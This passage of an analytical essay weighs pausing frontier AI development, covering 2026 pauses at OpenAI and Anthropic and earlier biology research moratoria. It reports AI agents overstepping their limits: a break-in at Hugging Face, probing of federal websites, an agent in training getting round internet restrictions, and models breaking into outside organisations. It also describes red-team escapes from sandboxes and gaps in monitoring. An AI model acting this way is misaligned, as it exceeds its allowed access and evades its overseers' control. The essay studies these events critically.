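The dispute depends on how much leaving the companies would raise the chance of a global agreement, and on how likely humanity is to survive without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement has a 10% chance of happening if careful people stay in the companies, and would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving. Without an agreement, the chance of survival is 50% if they stay and 40% if they leave. Staying then gives a 54% chance overall, and leaving is better only if it raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to more than 28%. But if the chance of survival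 without an agreement is only 10% if they stay and 8% if they leave, leaving is better if it raises the chance of an agreement to just over 12%. The case for SURA is therefore stronger when Plan C looks less likely to succeed.

Mowshowitz replies partly on moral grounds, arguing that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks public resignations obviously work. This claim has some support, since Alberto credits Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Amodei published his first essay soon afterwards, though he gives other reasons for writing it. Mowshowitz concedes that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears.

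A conditional pause could limit what a company loses by pausing alone. A company might stop training for three months and promise to continue the pause only if its main rivals joined. It would lose three months if none did, rather than dropping out of the race, and if they all joined, the companies would have coordinated a pause without a law.

Rivals might respond to a pause. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would join. He said "I think so" (Shapira, *Special Report*). A conditional pause would test such statements, because a company that had promised to stop if others did would have to stop or explain why not.

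Rivals could also just wait out the three months. According to a comment on Belrose's essay, halting alone is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. A deadline limits that advantage but also makes the offer easier to ignore.

Anthropic's current delay will end when the company is satisfied with its own security and alignment work. A rival cannot prolong it by joining, so the delay is not an offer of this kind. To make such an offer, Anthropic would have to name the companies it wanted to stop with it and say how each could check that the others had stopped. METR's researchers could probably confirm that Anthropic had stopped, but the other companies would need to give outsiders similar access.

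## What happened when development was paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or delayed some of their work in 2026 because of safety concerns. Neither made its pauses conditional on a rival pausing too, and both kept selling AI models throughout.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June | Use by selected organisations |
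| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Other training |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days, ending on 1 October | Sales of existing models |
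| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September until at least mid-November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects and new releases |

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause, which was small. OpenAI had let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the usual pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI cut off access and built new tests from the failures. This partly supports Belrose's view that researchers need stronger models to learn from, since nobody would have seen these failures without running the model. But OpenAI also chose to stop using the model while it applied what it had learned.

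The break-in at Hugging Face led to a much larger pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon brought back code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

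OpenAI used the pause to tighten isolation and monitoring and to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses. It also set a rule that after one of the most serious alerts, staff should stop whatever the model is doing unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra seemed close to the Critical level for hacking, which gave the company another reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over such concerns. Eleven days later, many jobs involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems.

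The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model was ready for release. The largest training run, for a later version of Astra, had restarted on 28 August. If OpenAI had held that run since 20 July, when it learned that its agents were responsible for the break-in, the hold lasted about five and a half weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

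OpenAI restarted the large run once it had judged for itself that its new safety and security requirements were in place. Just over three weeks later, an agent being trained got round the company's internet restrictions.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (Inference means running an existing model.) OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further.

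The report also shows how the summer's controls had worked in practice. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI's August rule allowed only 30 minutes.

OpenAI abandoned the model involved, even though its training had already penalised this behaviour. The case shows that a correct penalty is not enough to keep a model safe during training. It does not refute Belrose's claim that training would eliminate bad aims, because a model can do something penalised before training has removed the habit.

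The public learned of the wider pause on Friday 25 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The company describes this as 11 days after the pause began, in a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count must start from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider pause may have lasted only about a week.

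Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They sometimes succeeded, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these and barred the models from the internet during training. It found no easy way to escape that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

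Some of this work during the pause had a small public benefit that none of the company's customers had asked for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, which could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

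Outsiders had less opportunity to check OpenAI's own repairs. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival that relied on its public statements might have thought it was still paused.

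The September pause also led OpenAI to argue, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use to justify a risk. OpenAI presents this as a goal, because each more capable model may behave in ways nobody predicted. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and accepted that its new requirements slowed its releases.

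GPT-6.1 Astra was among the releases that were slowed. OpenAI halted its rollout on 28 September after the company's own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Supporters of the market argument can reasonably cite this case as evidence, since an assistant that exceeds its instructions would also annoy customers. But researchers inside the company found the problem before the release, and they may have worried more about another break-in than about lost sales.

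### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of its model Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is sharply critical of the company, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Some organisations could use Mythos earlier through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic could also still use the model in its own research, so the delay may have lost it customers without slowing development inside the laboratory.

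In August, Anthropic seemed less willing than OpenAI to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But at the end of the month, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then, its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

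The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to improve its next model's alignment and security against theft. Smaller research projects continued. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of another while it finished testing.

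Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the work meant to fill the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests those systems had significant weaknesses.

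The Tech Trenches post questions how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training start in January. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because its share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties. Even METR's researchers inside Anthropic would find it hard to establish whether the company would have been ready in November.

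The six-week delay is also short given how fast the company is moving. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

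### Whether safety work rose or fell

The companies' accounts all suggest that safety work increased. OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it moved work to its new systems, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that it shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic reassigned people who would otherwise have been making its models more capable. Neither company has published figures for safety spending before, during and after a pause, which would be much better evidence.

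Some safety work stopped as well. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking skills, which are meant to reveal danger, because the tests themselves had become dangerous. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations of its most capable models, so it presumably delayed some safety tests along with the training.

The companies mostly report security work, such as fixing vulnerabilities, isolating computers and watching what agents do. That makes sense after a break-in, and a company can finish much of it in a few weeks. Alignment research is slower. OpenAI says it extended its alignment training to more stages of its largest runs and trained its models to be more honest about their actions, but it is hard to tell how much of this it would have done without the pause.

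Gan assumes that eight months of research halve the danger of later models. As a rough estimate on that assumption, two extra weeks would make the company's later models about 4% less dangerous, and six weeks about 11%. Moving staff to safety work could reduce the danger further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

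The increase in safety work counts against the simplest version of the market argument's last premise, that companies lose interest in safety when they pause. But these companies paused because they wanted to do safety work, so the increase is unsurprising. They were also still competing. OpenAI needed a safe model to sell after its two-week pause, and it knew that customers could buy from Anthropic or Google in the meantime. The pauses therefore cannot show what would happen to safety work if a long, industry-wide pause removed much of the competition.

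### What rivals did in the meantime

No rival is known to have stopped work to match one of these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. The release shows that OpenAI could not expect its rivals to wait, though not that Anthropic sped up to take advantage, since it must have been preparing the model for some time.

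Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November while it was holding back the training of their successor, and Google kept releasing models too. To find out whether a pause made rivals go faster or slower, researchers would need to compare the rivals' actual schedules with their earlier plans, but companies keep those plans secret.

Investment in computing power also continued. In its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI announced that it had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. This hardly matters for a two-week pause, since a project of that size takes years. During a much longer pause, it would add to the build-up of unused computing power that Belrose and Bostrom fear.

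The companies that paused don't seem to have suffered much commercially. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise may not mean that investors liked the delay. But it doesn't support the worry that any slowdown would scare investors away and leave less money for safety. However, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

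Later pauses may put companies further behind their rivals. Rodriguez cites OpenAI's claim that its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a rival automated all of its research, it could make several months' worth of progress while OpenAI paused for one month. Companies might then be less willing to pause as they did in 2026, just when their models had become more dangerous.

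### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists have twice paused research across a whole field, and in both cases the pause led to rules that applied to more than one laboratory. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They feared the altered bacteria might escape and make people ill.

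The request had no legal force, but laboratories seem to have respected it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The group also agreed to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments.

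The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

The seven-month pause produced an agreement on precautions, but much of the knowledge about the danger came from later research. This supports Belrose's point that people learn by working with a technology. It also supports the people who called for the pause, because researchers did that later work under precautions they had agreed on before anyone knew how dangerous the research was.

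### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Like OpenAI's pauses, it followed accidents. Earlier that year, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of influenza.

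NIH at first halted 21 projects, then let about half of them continue. An advisory board studied the problem, and the government commissioned a risk-benefit assessment that ran to about a thousand pages. The assessment found too little data on human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect workers, so after three years of discussion nobody could say with much confidence how dangerous the research was.

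The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a rule requiring a panel to review the most dangerous projects before the government funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful in the next five years. Critics argued that the rule was too narrow, and in May 2025 President Trump again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.

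Both pauses ended, contrary to Barnett's worry that a temporary ban may never end. Scientists planned from the start of the recombinant DNA pause to meet and decide what to do next, which probably helped. The gain-of-function pause had no set date for such a decision and lasted more than five times as long. It may also have produced less, but the length and design of the pauses can't be the whole explanation because the two kinds of research differ so much.

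Competition was much weaker in both cases than it is in AI. Biologists who paused could lose grants or credit for a discovery, but they had few customers to lose. Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. But commercial interest was already growing, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause.

The gain-of-function pause worked because the government was paying for the research. It did not bind privately funded laboratories or those in other countries. No single funder could stop frontier AI developers in the same way, because their money comes from customers and many investors.

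Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules for a new technology early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the field. Companies already do most of the research on frontier AI. University researchers could still ask for a pause, but stopping their own work would not bring one about.
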